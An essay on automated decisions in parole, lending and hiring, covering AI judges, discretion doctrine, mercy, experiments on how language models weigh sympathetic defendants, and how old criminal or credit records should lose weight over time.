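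Eugene Volokh, a law professor, thinks AI judges should be assessed by their results. Tasioulas reports that Volokh would accept an AI judge whose opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as often as a human judge's do. "Rule-following is as rule-following does," Volokh writes. Tasioulas sets mercy and equity aside and tests the machines on consistency, where they should do best. He still has doubts, because he thinks the rule of law also requires a process in which the person can get an explanation and somebody is answerable for the decision. He doesn't rule out machines replacing judges.

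Coglianese makes a good argument that agencies could defend an algorithm by showing that it performs as well as the process it replaced. An inspector who fines a food company for warm refrigerators, he points out, has to explain only that the thermometer is accurate, not how it works. The comparison doesn't hold in the parole cases. An inspector who doubts a reading can take another with a different thermometer, but nobody can check Calvin Alexander's risk rating that way, because it is an estimate about a group. Coglianese's own worry is that an automated government would lack empathy, though he warns against exaggerating how much empathy human bureaucracies have now.

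Judges can also change their minds about what a law means. Van Grunsven (2026) argues in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* that modern law helps people see morally important things they had missed, and that AI judges would disrupt this. The Dutch Council of State's 2019 ruling on childcare benefits is a fair example of what she means. A program with the old reading built in would have kept demanding full repayment until someone rewrote it. But the judges took years to change their reading, and the delay harmed thousands of families.

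### The duty to listen

English law has long had a doctrine for officials who refuse to use their discretion. In *Rex v Port of London Authority Ex parte Kynoch Ltd* (1919), a company wanted a licence to build a deep-water wharf on the Thames. Lord Justice Bankes saw no objection to an authority that adopts a policy for legitimate reasons, tells the applicant what it is, and then follows it unless the case is exceptional. He contrasted this with an authority that resolves never to hear a certain kind of application, whoever makes it.

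The leading case is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders and applied for investment grants. The ministry could choose which equipment to support, and its policy was to give nothing for items that cost less than £25 each. The cylinders cost about £20 each. The judges let the policy stand. Lord Reid accepted that a department with many similar applications will develop a policy so precise that it might as well be a rule, and he saw nothing wrong with that as long as the department was always willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say".

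The principle carries over fairly easily to software, though neither court was considering it. A public body may use a threshold, even a strict one, and refuse nearly everyone below it, but it may not build a system in which new information can't reach a person with the authority to act on it. A box on the form for "other circumstances" isn't enough if nobody reads it, and neither is a telephone line whose staff can only repeat the score. Citron's warning about automation bias also applies, since an official who always defers to the computer isn't really listening to the applicant.

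The doctrine against fettering discretion binds only public bodies, so Dobbs can't use it against a private lender. It also applies only where the official has discretion. A parole board in England that refused to look past a risk score might be fettering its discretion, but Louisiana's board has no discretion to look past the score. Only a change to the statute, such as a hardship clause, would help there.

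Hearing exceptions also costs less than deciding every case individually. The rule described earlier costs 1 per case and makes mistakes in 5% of cases, at 50 each, for a total of 3.50 per case. If 3 in every 100 people write in with new information and an official spends 10 on each, that adds 0.30 per case. If two of those three were among the rule's mistakes and the official corrects them, the agency saves 1.00 per case and the total falls to 2.80. Above roughly 129,000 cases, the rule with an official to hear exceptions costs less than even the machine-applied standard.

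The weak point in this calculation is the figure of 3 in 100. It counts only people who understood the refusal, knew they could answer it and were able to put their case in writing, so an agency can't assume that the other 97 had nothing new to say. Many of the people Robodebt pursued, for example, never saw the letter.

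## Can a machine show mercy, and would that be fair?

If Irene Dobbs spent four months in a coma, an official who listens can help her because she can tell them something the lender doesn't know. If she overspent, the lender already knows what she did, and its estimate of her risk may be as good as anyone could make it. If she still asks for the loan, she is asking for mercy, and philosophers were arguing about whether mercy is fair long before anyone thought of letting software decide.

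### The equality objection

Like Dobbs, another invented applicant, Martin Reyes, knowingly ran up a card debt he couldn't pay, cleared it in 2023 and scores 648. The lender approves Dobbs and refuses Reyes. Mercy then seems to be either a correction or an injustice. If the lender has a good reason to treat them differently, the threshold was wrong for people like Dobbs, and approving her only corrects it. Without a good reason, the lender has wronged Reyes.

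Markosian (2013), in *Two Puzzles About Mercy*, traces a version of the problem to the medieval theologian Anselm, who asked how anyone, God or a judge, could be both just and merciful. Justice seemed to him to mean giving people what they deserve, and mercy to mean treating them less harshly than that.

The legal scholar Dan Markel thought criminal courts should choose justice over mercy. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, explains his position through the case of a woman who has committed a premeditated murder. The law requires a fifty-year sentence, and her lawyer asks for less because she once won a medal for bravery in the army. The medal has no bearing on the murder or her blame for it. For Markel, a shorter sentence would treat other murderers unequally, give her less than she deserves, lower the standing of her victim and overrule the voters whose representatives set the penalty.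 According to Hessick (2025), in *Equality and Justice*, Markel built on the same principle in a long manuscript, unpublished at his death, in which he asked whether indeterminate sentencing, where a parole board usually decides when a prisoner leaves, is unconstitutional.

A fixed scoring model does much of what Markel wanted. Dobbs and Reyes have the same file, so it gives them the same score and the same answer. If Markel was right, a machine's inability to show mercy is an advantage.

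### Replies to the objection

Perhaps Reyes has no grounds for complaint. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, quoted in McLeod (2024), described mercy as "best viewed as a free gift", and a woman who gives ten dollars to one beggar doesn't wrong the next one. The comparison fits the car lender fairly well, because it is risking its own money. Reyes has no right to a loan that the lender expects to lose money on, though he could object if it preferred Dobbs because of her race. The comparison fits a judge or a parole board badly, because their powers belong to the public. Murphy himself thought that a creditor could waive a debt out of kindness but that a judge has a duty to impose the just sentence, and Gray quotes him calling mercy a "product of morally dangerous sentimentality".

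Nussbaum (1993) argues in *Equity and Mercy* that judges should look at an offender as a good reader looks at a character in a novel, following the hardships and pressures that led to the act. Someone who reads Dobbs and Reyes this way will rarely find them the same. Perhaps she grew up in a house where nobody opened the bills, and he was a bookkeeper who thought he could get away with it. But a sympathetic reader can find something special in almost anyone. A loan officer who likes Dobbs will hear about her childhood and may never ask Reyes about his.

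Duff's answer in *The Intrusion of Mercy* doesn't depend on differences in blame. He imagines going to a friend's house to confront him about a betrayal, and learning at the door that the friend's wife has just died. Any decent person would drop the subject, because it would be inhuman to insist that the man think about his wrongdoing now. The death doesn't excuse the betrayal, which came earlier, and it would be crass to call it a punishment. Duff believes that criminal punishment is also a way of making someone face what he did, so a judge may have the same reason to let a newly widowed offender go with only a conviction. The worse the crime, the greater the offender's suffering must be to justify this, and some crimes are too serious to put aside. Another offender who committed the same crime and has lost nobody can't complain about his full sentence, because the judge had a good reason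 that doesn't apply to him.

That seems right to me, but it leaves out the offender who is also newly widowed and whose judge felt no pity. He does have a complaint, and a program might have helped him, since it would show the same leniency to everyone whose file recorded a recent bereavement.

Yet on Duff's account a program could not show him mercy. The judge, acting as a judge, has to ignore the wife's death because it has nothing to do with the crime. She takes it into account as a human being who happens to hold the office, which is why Duff calls mercy an intrusion into the law. A sentencing program has no role apart from sentencing, so if its designers add bereavement to its inputs, bereavement becomes another ordinary sentencing factor. Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, holds instead that mercy is a form of charity towards wrongdoers that has a proper place in deliberation about punishment,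 alongside what they deserve. Duff concedes that this disagreement may make little practical difference in a courtroom. It matters more for software, because if Tasioulas is right, mercy is at least something designers could try to program.

The legal scholar Martha Minow accepts in *When Should Law Forgive?* (2019) that law should make more room for forgiveness, but she worries about who receives it. US bankruptcy law, for example, is much more lenient towards failed companies than towards people with student loans. Like Markel, she is concerned about equality, but this leads her towards forgiving more people and him towards forgiving nobody.

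### Who gets mercy now

There is plenty of evidence that officials grant leniency unequally. Barkow (2024) reports in *When Mercy Discriminates* that George W. Bush pardoned 189 people as president, all but 13 of them white. Governor Haley Barbour of Mississippi granted clemency to 221 people, 31% of whom were Black, though Black people made up 64.9% of the state's prisoners. In Georgia, a study led by David Baldus found that people who killed a white victim were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as similar defendants who killed a Black victim. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed the study was valid but still upheld McCleskey's death sentence, accepting the risk of bias as a consequence of letting juries spare some defendants.

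Taking away officials' power to be lenient may not make punishment more equal. American legislatures tried it in the 1980s and 1990s with mandatory minimum sentences and binding guidelines, which some supporters hoped would end racial disparities. Barkow argues that these laws made sentences harsher but not more equal. Judges lost discretion, but prosecutors could still choose the charge, and Rehavi and Starr (2014) found that Black defendants had 1.75 times the odds of white defendants of facing a charge that carried a mandatory minimum. The US Sentencing Commission concluded that the new rules had harmed Black offenders more than judges' discretion had just before the change.

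The same could easily happen with automation. Even if Louisiana forbade anyone to depart from a TIGER score, police officers would still have decided whom to arrest for marijuana, and parole officers whom to report for staying out after curfew. A rule against leniency at the last step prevents favouritism only at that step.

Barkow would rather keep leniency and grant it by broad categories, which officials should check for racial skew before adopting them. Barack Obama's clemency initiative focused on prisoners who had served ten years and would have received a shorter sentence under current law, and it recruited lawyers to work for applicants without charge. Of those who received clemency, 70.9% were Black, 19.1% were white and 8.7% were Hispanic. These figures mostly reflect who was in the category, since many of the prisoners were serving old sentences for crack cocaine, and most people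 convicted of federal crack offences were Black. They don't show whether officials chose fairly within that category. Federal compassionate release, which lets courts free prisoners who are seriously ill, elderly or needed at home, is better evidence, because researchers compared approval rates across groups. The rates differed by only 2.2% between racial groups, but by much more between places. In fiscal year 2020, judges in the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, granted 47.5% of requests, and judges in the Fifth, which includes Louisiana, granted 13.7%.

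Some people wouldn't call this sort of leniency mercy. In January 2003, Governor George Ryan commuted the sentence of everyone on death row in Illinois because he thought the state's system of capital punishment was broken. Duff says this isn't the kind of mercy that interests him, since Ryan was reacting to a bad system and not to any particular prisoner's suffering. Its advantage over that kind is that no prisoner on death row could complain that Ryan had spared someone else instead.

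### Mercy as a rule and mercy as a pattern

Dagan and Baron (2023) argue in *The Compassionate Computer* that a sentencing algorithm could include at least some mercy. They distinguish **justice mercy** from **pure mercy**. Justice mercy responds to a reason that affects how heavy a punishment really is, such as unusually harsh suffering. A deductive algorithm, which applies rules written by people, can handle it if the reason can be included in a calculation of proportionate punishment. Pure mercy departs from justice and is unpredictable, so nobody can write its rules in advance. Dagan and Baron think it could come mainly from an inductive algorithm, which finds patterns in past cases.

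Justice mercy is easy to illustrate. Suppose a legislature decides that a year in prison is as hard on someone who is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair as 1.25 years are on other prisoners. A man in that condition throughout a 20-year sentence, the length that Calvin Alexander is serving in Louisiana, would then go free after

20 ÷ 1.25 = 16 years.

The program would treat every prisoner with the same disabilities in the same way, so the equality objection doesn't apply. The hard part is choosing the 1.25, a moral judgment that somebody has to make and defend. A list of hardships will also miss some. *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution*, an essay proposing that legislatures write mercy into sentencing law, suggests naming factors such as remorse, past abuse or a child's terminal illness. It warns against trying to name them all, partly because the same fact can favour mercy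 in one case and not in another.

Duff would say that the prisoner freed after 16 years has received justice rather than mercy, because the law now counts his disability and the shorter sentence is the punishment he deserves. This seems to be a general problem for justice mercy, since the more exactly someone can write it as a rule, the less reason there is to call it mercy. The label probably won't matter to a prisoner who gets out four years earlier.

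Pure mercy is much harder for a machine, partly because it is rare. If past governors freed eight of 100 prisoners with similar files, a model that gives each prisoner the most likely outcome will free nobody, because refusal is always more likely. Its designers could have it free people at random at the old rate of 8%, which would keep mercy unpredictable but make it a lottery. Or they could have it rank the prisoners and free the eight who most resemble the people governors freed before, in which case mercy would depend entirely on what those people had in common.

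In Mississippi, white people received 64% of Barbour's grants but made up 33.9% of prisoners. Relative to their numbers in prison, they received about four times as many grants as Black people. This comparison is rough, because a governor can also pardon people who have left prison. A model trained on those grants would tend to reproduce the gap. Hiding race from it might not help much. Barkow describes a RAND Corporation study of federal pardons that found successful applicants tended to have white-collar convictions, steady jobs, charitable work, lawyers and the support of a probation officer, all of which may be easier for a white or wealthy applicant to have. A model could learn to favor those things without data on anyone's race.

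Records of past decisions may also leave out the real reason for mercy. A governor moved by a letter from a prisoner's daughter may record only that the prisoner behaved well. A model trained on that record would learn that good behaviour leads to mercy, though it had little to do with why the governor acted.

Even if the pattern were fair, the model would not be doing what the governor did. Once the model has spent ten years freeing everyone with a certain profile, the next prisoner who fits it will expect to go free, and he will have a reasonable complaint if he doesn't. Murphy's free gift will have become something like an entitlement. That may be better for prisoners, but it seems to leave little of the pure mercy that Dagan and Baron wanted to preserve.

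One advantage a model has over a governor is that researchers can give it the same file a thousand times with one fact changed and see whether that fact affects the answer.

### How language models treat a sympathetic defendant

Posner and Saran ran this kind of test on language models in two experiments based on earlier studies of US federal judges. Language models have learned from a huge range of writing, not just old pardons, so they might respond to a sympathetic person in ways that a pardon-predicting program wouldn't.

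In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 judges. A tribunal had convicted a military commander of aiding and abetting after he supplied an army that killed civilians. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required this proof, which favoured reversing the conviction, and others received one that didn't, which favoured upholding it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and helped to lead a reconciliation commission after the war, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant 25 times, for 100 decisions.

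The clearest difference came when the defendant was Horvat and the precedent favoured upholding his conviction. GPT-4o upheld it all 25 times, while only about 40% of the judges did. In a statistical analysis of all the cases, judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold a conviction if the defendant was Vuković. GPT-4o was six points less likely to do so, which could be chance, but it followed the precedent. In an earlier study, 91 law students behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran take this as a sign that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals, since few people think students make better judges. I don't think that follows, because a student could be better than a judge at ignoring a defendant's personality and worse at most of the rest of the job.

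The judges who reversed Horvat's conviction were ruling that the tribunal should not have found him guilty, and his regret after the war had little to do with that question. Because they were not sparing a guilty man, the reversals don't establish that the judges were merciful and the machine was not. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons. Horvat and Vuković differed in nationality as well as remorse, so the experiment can't show which one influenced the judges. Their apparent compassion may have been partly a preference for Croats over Serbs.

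Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o more responsive. In one prompt they told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, and in another they told it to consider whether the defendant had expressed regret. Neither instruction produced a sympathy effect. When GPT-4o mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation, it wrote, correctly, that this "does not negate his culpability". Asked to predict how 25 judges would vote, it answered that 18 would uphold the conviction in three of the four versions and 17 in the other. These predictions averaged out the human judges' exceptions for Horvat, much as the average discussed above hid the eight freed prisoners.

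Some newer models did respond to the defendant's character, though not reliably. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it read summaries of the longest documents. But by their own account, the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so the summaries can't be the whole explanation.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary case, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 judges. Gary Rodgers crashed a car and badly injured his friend Beatrice Parker, whose pain and suffering the court valued at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied. The case had eight versions, which varied the rule for choosing the law, the place of the accident, and which of the two people was more sympathetic, based on details such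 as their jobs. Half the versions used Wyoming's rule, which picks the state where the accident happened. The other half used South Dakota's standard, which picks the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on GPT-5.

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, and the judges gave it 52% of the time. Neither favoured the sympathetic party. The judges may have been responding to the injuries. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, and they may have thought it wrong to leave Parker with a third of her damages, whatever they thought of her character. But this kindness to her would have left Rodgers to pay about half of the full $750,000 himself. Posner and Saran doubt that all of the judges' departures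 from the legally correct answer were mistakes, because South Dakota's standard is vague enough to give a judge some choice. If they are right, the judges decided correctly more than 52% of the time.

Several models took part in both experiments, and comparing their results makes it hard to see the sympathy effects as a sign of compassion.

| Decision-maker | Swayed by sympathy in the war crimes case? | Followed the law in the car accident case |
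|---|---|---|
| Human judges (31 and 61) | Yes | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | At one of two settings | 50% |
| o4-mini | No | 79% |
| GPT-4o | No | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At one of two settings, against the sympathetic man | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 100% |

Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 were the only models that ever leaned towards Horvat, and they were also the two that got the car case wrong half the time. They may simply have been worse at keeping to the question. Posner and Saran expect models to keep getting stricter about the law, and wonder whether this makes them better or worse judges.

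Neither experiment tested mercy. One case was about guilt and the other about which state's law to use, and no model could reduce a penalty. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant in both, so ignoring it was right. A proper test would tell a model that it may shorten a sentence out of compassion, hold the crime and the blame constant, and vary circumstances such as whether the offender is ill or has lost his wife. It would also vary things that shouldn't matter, such as his race or how well his lawyer writes.

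It would also have to repeat each case many times. When Posner and Saran reran the war crimes experiment with the same settings, 24 of GPT-4o's 100 decisions came out differently, although the overall pattern held. They also cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), who asked several models which side should win a series of invented legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. GPT-5 was perfectly consistent in the car case, but Klerman and Spamann had designed that case to have a correct answer, and a plea for mercy often has none. If a quarter of such pleas would come out differently on another try, the prisoner's freedom would depend on luck, as it already does when Louisiana assigns parole panels at random. An agency could make the results steadier by running the model 100 times and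 taking the majority answer, but someone who was granted mercy in 30 of those runs would then always be refused.

### Judging mercy by its results

The war crimes experiment shows a problem with Eugene Volokh's test, which measures only whether a machine's opinions persuade expert lawyers as often as a human judge's do. The judges gave ordinary legal reasons in their opinions and did not mention Horvat's character, so a lawyer who read the opinions one at a time would not have known that it mattered. The lawyer would miss a machine's favouritism in the same way. To detect this, Volokh's test would need many decisions on cases that differ in a single fact, which are easier to get from a machine than from a person.

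With that change, the test is a good one for leniency because it can establish whether a system spares people for defensible reasons and spares everyone to whom those reasons apply. Mercy depends partly on motive, so the test can't establish whether the system is merciful. As Barkow points out, an official who cuts a sentence to save public money isn't showing mercy, even if the prisoner experiences it that way. No one has demonstrated that a program has compassion, so any mercy in its decisions probably belongs to the people who chose to build leniency into it.

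For Dobbs, this may not matter much, since she can drive the car whatever the lender's motive was. It matters more in a criminal court, where a sentence is also a public statement about what someone did. Under the proposal to write mercy into sentencing law, a judge would first decide what the offender deserves, and only then consider the evidence for mercy and any danger to the public. If he thinks a man deserves two years in prison but gives him community service because of his remorse, he has to say so aloud. Otherwise, according to the proposal, the man may think he has benefited from a mistake, or that the state is trying to save money. If a program spared someone without explanation, that person could easily think the same.

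## How long does an old offence or default say anything about a person?

If a burglary from 20 years ago no longer helps predict what the burglar will do, an employer who ignores it is not being lenient. Criminologists have spent about two decades trying to work out when an old offence stops being useful for prediction. Most of their findings concern crime rather than debt, and nearly all depend on one statistic.

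### The chance of a new offence next year

The **hazard rate** is the chance that someone will offend in the coming year, among people who have stayed clean until now. Researchers usually have to count arrests or convictions instead of offences, so for year *t* after a first arrest they calculate

*h*(*t*) = people with a new arrest in year *t* ÷ people with no new arrest before year *t*.

Suppose 1,000 people have a first arrest, and 160 of them are arrested again within a year. The hazard for the first year is 16%. The hazard for the second year is the share of the remaining 840 who are arrested during that year. An employer whose applicant has gone nine years without another arrest needs the hazard for the tenth year.

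The hazard can fall steeply even if nobody changes. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 have a 30% chance of arrest every year and the other 500 have a 2% chance. The first-year hazard is 16%, as before. But the high-risk people soon drop out of the clean group, and after nine years only about 20 of them are still in it, alongside 417 of the others. The hazard for the tenth year is

(20 × 0.30 + 417 × 0.02) ÷ 437 = 3.3%.

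People do change, and steady work, a stable marriage and getting older are all associated with giving up crime. But in *Statement of Shawn D. Bushway*, his evidence to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Bushway warned that time since the last conviction may be a good signal of low risk without being a cause of it. An employer can use the signal whether or not time itself lowers the risk. But it can't conclude from nine years without a conviction that an applicant has reformed, because he may never have been much of a risk.

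### When the risk evens out

Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway (2006), in *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism*, used police records on 13,160 males born in Philadelphia in 1958. They found that the risk of offending among those with an arrest fell quickly towards the risk among those without one. After five years the gap was small but still statistically significant.

Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, used a much bigger sample of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest in New York State was in 1980, with 27 years of later records. They looked for when each group's hazard fell to the arrest rate of all New Yorkers of the same age. The table shows how many clean years this took.

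| First arrest for | At age 16 | At age 18 | At age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the general population includes people with recent arrests. At the crossing point, the chance of an arrest in the next year was still around 10%. The arrest statistics also count a man with three arrests in a year three times, which overstates the average New Yorker's risk.

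Blumstein and Nakamura therefore made a second comparison, with people who had never been arrested. The hazard for that group was below 3% even at age 16, and people with a record came close to that level but never reached it. So the answer depends on how much extra risk an employer will accept. With a tolerance of five percentage points, which is generous when the baseline risk is below 3%, 18-year-olds needed 4.8 clean years after a property crime and 8.0 after a violent one.

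Blumstein and Nakamura (2010), in *Potential of Redemption in Criminal Background Checks*, cut the tolerance to three points and looked only at people whose first arrest led to a conviction. For those aged 19 or 20, the waiting times rose to 5.8 years for property crimes and 10.6 for violent ones. FBI records also showed that some people with no further arrests in New York had been arrested in other states. Including those arrests multiplied the hazard by between 1.1 and 2.0, generally by more in the later years, so even the longer waiting times are probably too short.

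Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011), in *Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks*, found that young first offenders in the Netherlands resembled people without convictions after about ten years without a new conviction, and older offenders sooner. People with extensive records took more than 20 years or never reached that point.

The background-check industry has emphasised the remaining gap. CDIA, a trade association for US credit bureaus and screening companies, promotes a critique by Jeff Sedgwick, a former director of the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, which mainly argues that people with a criminal history remain more likely to offend than people without one. That seems to be right on average for people of the same age, but employers hire people of different ages. In *Redeemed Compared to Whom?*, DeWitt, Bushway and colleagues (2017) describe a firm that ignores convictions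 once they are ten years old. The firm makes a man convicted at 20 wait until he is 30, while it hires 25-year-olds without records who may be riskier than he is. Using data on 139,697 people hired for entry-level jobs in long-term care, they found that the usual standards were too strict even for many workers with no record.

The newest figures also show the risk falling over time. RAND's *Having Trouble Finding Good Workers?* (2026) follows people whose first conviction, at 22, was for a misdemeanor, a minor offence. After one clean year, 3% are expected to be convicted again within the next year. After five clean years the figure is 2%, the same as for people with no convictions, and after nine it is 1.6%. These rates are far below New York's, partly because many arrests never lead to a conviction. RAND also estimates that a 20-year-old with no convictions and a 35-year-old who served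 six months for a felony at 30 have about the same chance of being convicted within a year, roughly 2.2%.

### What a lifetime count leaves out

A score that uses only lifetime totals, such as the number of convictions, ignores how long ago each offence or default happened. It treats a man with convictions from 2004 and 2006 the same as a man with convictions from 2023 and 2025.

In the invented group of 1,000, a score built on arrest count would give everyone a 16% risk, which is correct in the first year. Nine years later, it would still give 16% to the 437 people who had stayed clean, though their real risk was 3.3%. A study that tested the score by following people for a year after their arrest would miss this error, because it appears only when someone uses the score later.

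*Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) proposes the **reset principle**, that whoever runs a background check should estimate the person's risk on the day of the check, not on the day of the last conviction or release. The paper applies this principle in a model built from North Carolina conviction data on more than a million people. After enough time without a new conviction, even the people with the highest initial risk had a risk similar to that of people who started with the lowest. This doesn't contradict the Dutch finding, because everyone in the North Carolina comparison had a conviction.

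The principle would not have helped Calvin Alexander much in Louisiana. The North Carolina model covers people living in the community, where a prisoner can't build up crime-free years. A fair estimate for him would have to use evidence from prison, such as his disciplinary record, which TIGER leaves out.

Clean time also depends on policing. Someone who smokes marijuana in a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to have their clean time reset than someone who does so in a quiet suburb. Bushway and colleagues warn that any such model will reflect the biases in its data, but they argue that an imperfect tool could still give people more opportunities than present methods do.

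### Three ways to make a record fade

According to the National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), a speaker at a criminology meeting in the early 1970s opposed putting criminal records on computers because computers didn't understand redemption. Another panelist replied that paper records didn't either, but computers could at least be taught.

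The simplest lesson is a fixed **cutoff**, under which a record counts in full until a certain date and then not at all. Another is gradual **decay**. If a record starts at 40 points and has a three-year half-life, then after *t* years it is worth

40 × (1/2)^(*t*/3).

That makes 20 points after three years, 10 after six and 5 after nine. The third method is a full **recalculation**, in which the system estimates the person's risk again from everything now known, including age and time since the last offence or default. The table compares a seven-year cutoff and a three-year half-life with RAND's figures for a misdemeanor at age 22, which approximate the result of a recalculation.

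| Clean years | Points with cutoff | Points with half-life | Chance of a new conviction next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 32 | 3% |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 3% |
| 5 | 40 | 13 | 2% |
| 6 | 40 | 10 | 1.8% |
| 7 | 0 | 8 | 1.7% |
| 9 | 0 | 5 | 1.6% |

After five years the extra risk has gone, at least by comparison with RAND's 2% for people with no convictions. The cutoff still charges the person 40 points and the half-life 13. (A comparison with people of the same age would be stricter, since first convictions also become rarer as people get older.)

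The choice of method could decide Irene Dobbs's loan. Suppose she would score 688 without her default, and the lender's model takes off a flat 40 points for seven years. She would then score 648, below the threshold of 660. If the penalty instead halved every three years, a default from March 2022 would take off only 13 points by December 2026, and she would pass with 675.

Recalculation is more accurate than a fixed cutoff or a half-life. In the New York figures, people arrested for burglary at 18 took 3.8 years to fall to the same risk of arrest as others their age, and people arrested for robbery at 16 took 8.5 years. At those points, both groups had about a 10% chance of arrest in the next year. A seven-year cutoff would penalise the burglary group for three years too long and clear the robbery group 18 months too early. The half-life would then give the burglary group a 17-point penalty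 and the robbery group a 6-point penalty, even though their risks were equal. A good recalculation would give both the same score.

A half-life can still describe an average fairly well. *The Sexual Recidivism Rates of Women Are Still Low* (Hanson, Cortoni and Sandler, 2025) reports that the risk that a man convicted of a sexual offence will commit another halves, on average, for every five years he goes without a new sexual offence. But a curve that fits the average can be badly wrong for some groups. In a high-risk group described in *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend*, the hazard stayed roughly level for ten years and then fell sharply. Supervision in the community may have held it down at first, or slow court cases may have delayed the convictions. For this group, a three-year half-life would have removed 90% of the points by year ten, before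 the hazard had fallen.

The cutoff gives people the best **notice**, since anyone can know the date in advance. If a lender published its half-life, a determined applicant could also work out when she would pass. With recalculation, her score might drop even if she did everything right, because the lender had retrained its model.

Each method can also be gamed in a different way. A cutoff encourages people to delay applying until the date has passed, which seems harmless, because they have to stay out of trouble while they wait. Gaming by institutions is more worrying. If the clock restarted whenever a debt changed hands, a collector could keep a default on someone's record for longer by selling the debt, so US credit reporting counts from the original missed payment. With decay, the institution can choose a longer half-life, and if it chose ten years, the 40 points would still be 21 after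 nine years. Recalculation gives applicants more ways to influence their scores. RAND advises employers to treat a completed vocational or educational programme as a sign of change, but if a certificate reliably improved people's scores, those who hadn't changed would get certificates too, making them a weaker sign.

Checking a cutoff takes one subtraction. Checking a half-life takes a formula and a calculator, and checking a recalculation takes the model and the data. An institution can make a recalculation easier to check, as the UK government does by publishing the coefficients of a model that predicts sexual reoffending, along with the model's probabilities for different lengths of offence-free time. Few applicants could use such figures without help.

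For a car loan or an ordinary job, a half-life followed by a cutoff is probably the best compromise. Dobbs would know the date when her default stopped counting, and she would gain 8 points that day instead of 40, so it would matter much less whether she applied a week before or a week after. Parole is different because a wrong estimate can seriously harm the prisoner and the public, which justifies a recalculation and an independent check.

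### Should a record lapse while it still predicts?

When a person's risk has fallen to the level an employer accepts from everyone else, letting the record lapse harms nobody. The decision is harder when the record still has some predictive value. Fenwick and colleagues draw on two philosophers to argue that even accurate records should not govern a person's life indefinitely.

In Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, a wrongdoer confesses, but the person judging him refuses to respond and treats the deed as the whole truth about him. Hegel calls this the hard heart. He thinks the judge is a hypocrite, because judging is itself an act done from a partial point of view, and forgiveness comes only when the judge admits this. Hannah Arendt writes in *The Human Condition* that, because nobody can undo what they have done, our capacity to act would be "confined to one single deed" without forgiveness.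 Fenwick and colleagues take from Hegel the danger that an old deed may come to define who someone is, and from Arendt the danger that it may keep affecting what happens to them. They call a system that keeps judging people by their history, with no means of reconsidering, a "technological hard heart", though they don't suppose that software has moral attitudes.

Arendt fits their purpose better than Hegel does. Hegel's forgiveness responds to a confession, but a record that lapses on a set date does so whether or not the person repents. A lender who estimates that Dobbs has a 15% chance of default also isn't claiming to know the whole truth about her. Fenwick and colleagues reply that in practice people soon read a probability as a description of character. That does seem to happen with labels such as "high risk", and it is a good reason to reword them but a weaker reason to ignore the probability.

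Their proposal is a **right to remain unfinished**, which would stop any record, profile or model from having the final word on who a person is or may become. It contains four more specific rights:

1. Older records should ordinarily carry less weight.
2. A person should be able to ask for a second look and offer later conduct as evidence.
3. A conclusion drawn from a record, such as a "high risk" rating, should expire unless someone reassesses it, and should not pass unexamined into another score.
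4. For specified decisions, the use of a record should end after a set time, even if the record stays in an archive.

The first three are largely compatible with accurate prediction, and the third is close to the reset principle. The fourth could require an institution to ignore information that would improve its decision, so it needs the strongest justification.

Fenwick and colleagues accept that victims may have good reason to want serious records preserved, and that nobody should use forgiveness to tell victims to keep quiet. Keeping the archive gives victims a lasting acknowledgement of the crime, but a woman seeking a protective order against a man with an old assault conviction also needs the judge to be able to use that conviction. Fenwick and colleagues leave room for this, since they would let a record count for longer when the new decision involves a closely related risk.

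Employers worry about what their staff may do to customers and about being sued for hiring them. CDIA (2017) describes employees with criminal records who committed offences at work after their employers had checked them poorly or not at all. These cases are terrible, but the list leaves out employees with records who did nothing wrong and offences by people whose checks were clean. Blumstein and Nakamura suggest that state laws could protect employers who follow a reasonable analysis of risk. That would make hiring easier, but it could make it harder for people hurt by an employee to get compensation.

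The risk to the public of disregarding a record early depends on the offence. According to RAND, 1,000 people who are one year past a misdemeanor will have about 30 new convictions in the next year, compared with 20 among 1,000 people with no record. Refusing to hire any of the first group would keep out 970 people who were not going to be convicted of anything. But for sexual offences, Hanson and colleagues give the example of men whose risk of reoffending is 20% over the first five years. After five years without an offence, they would still have a 10% chance of committing one in the next five, and schools should be allowed to consider that.

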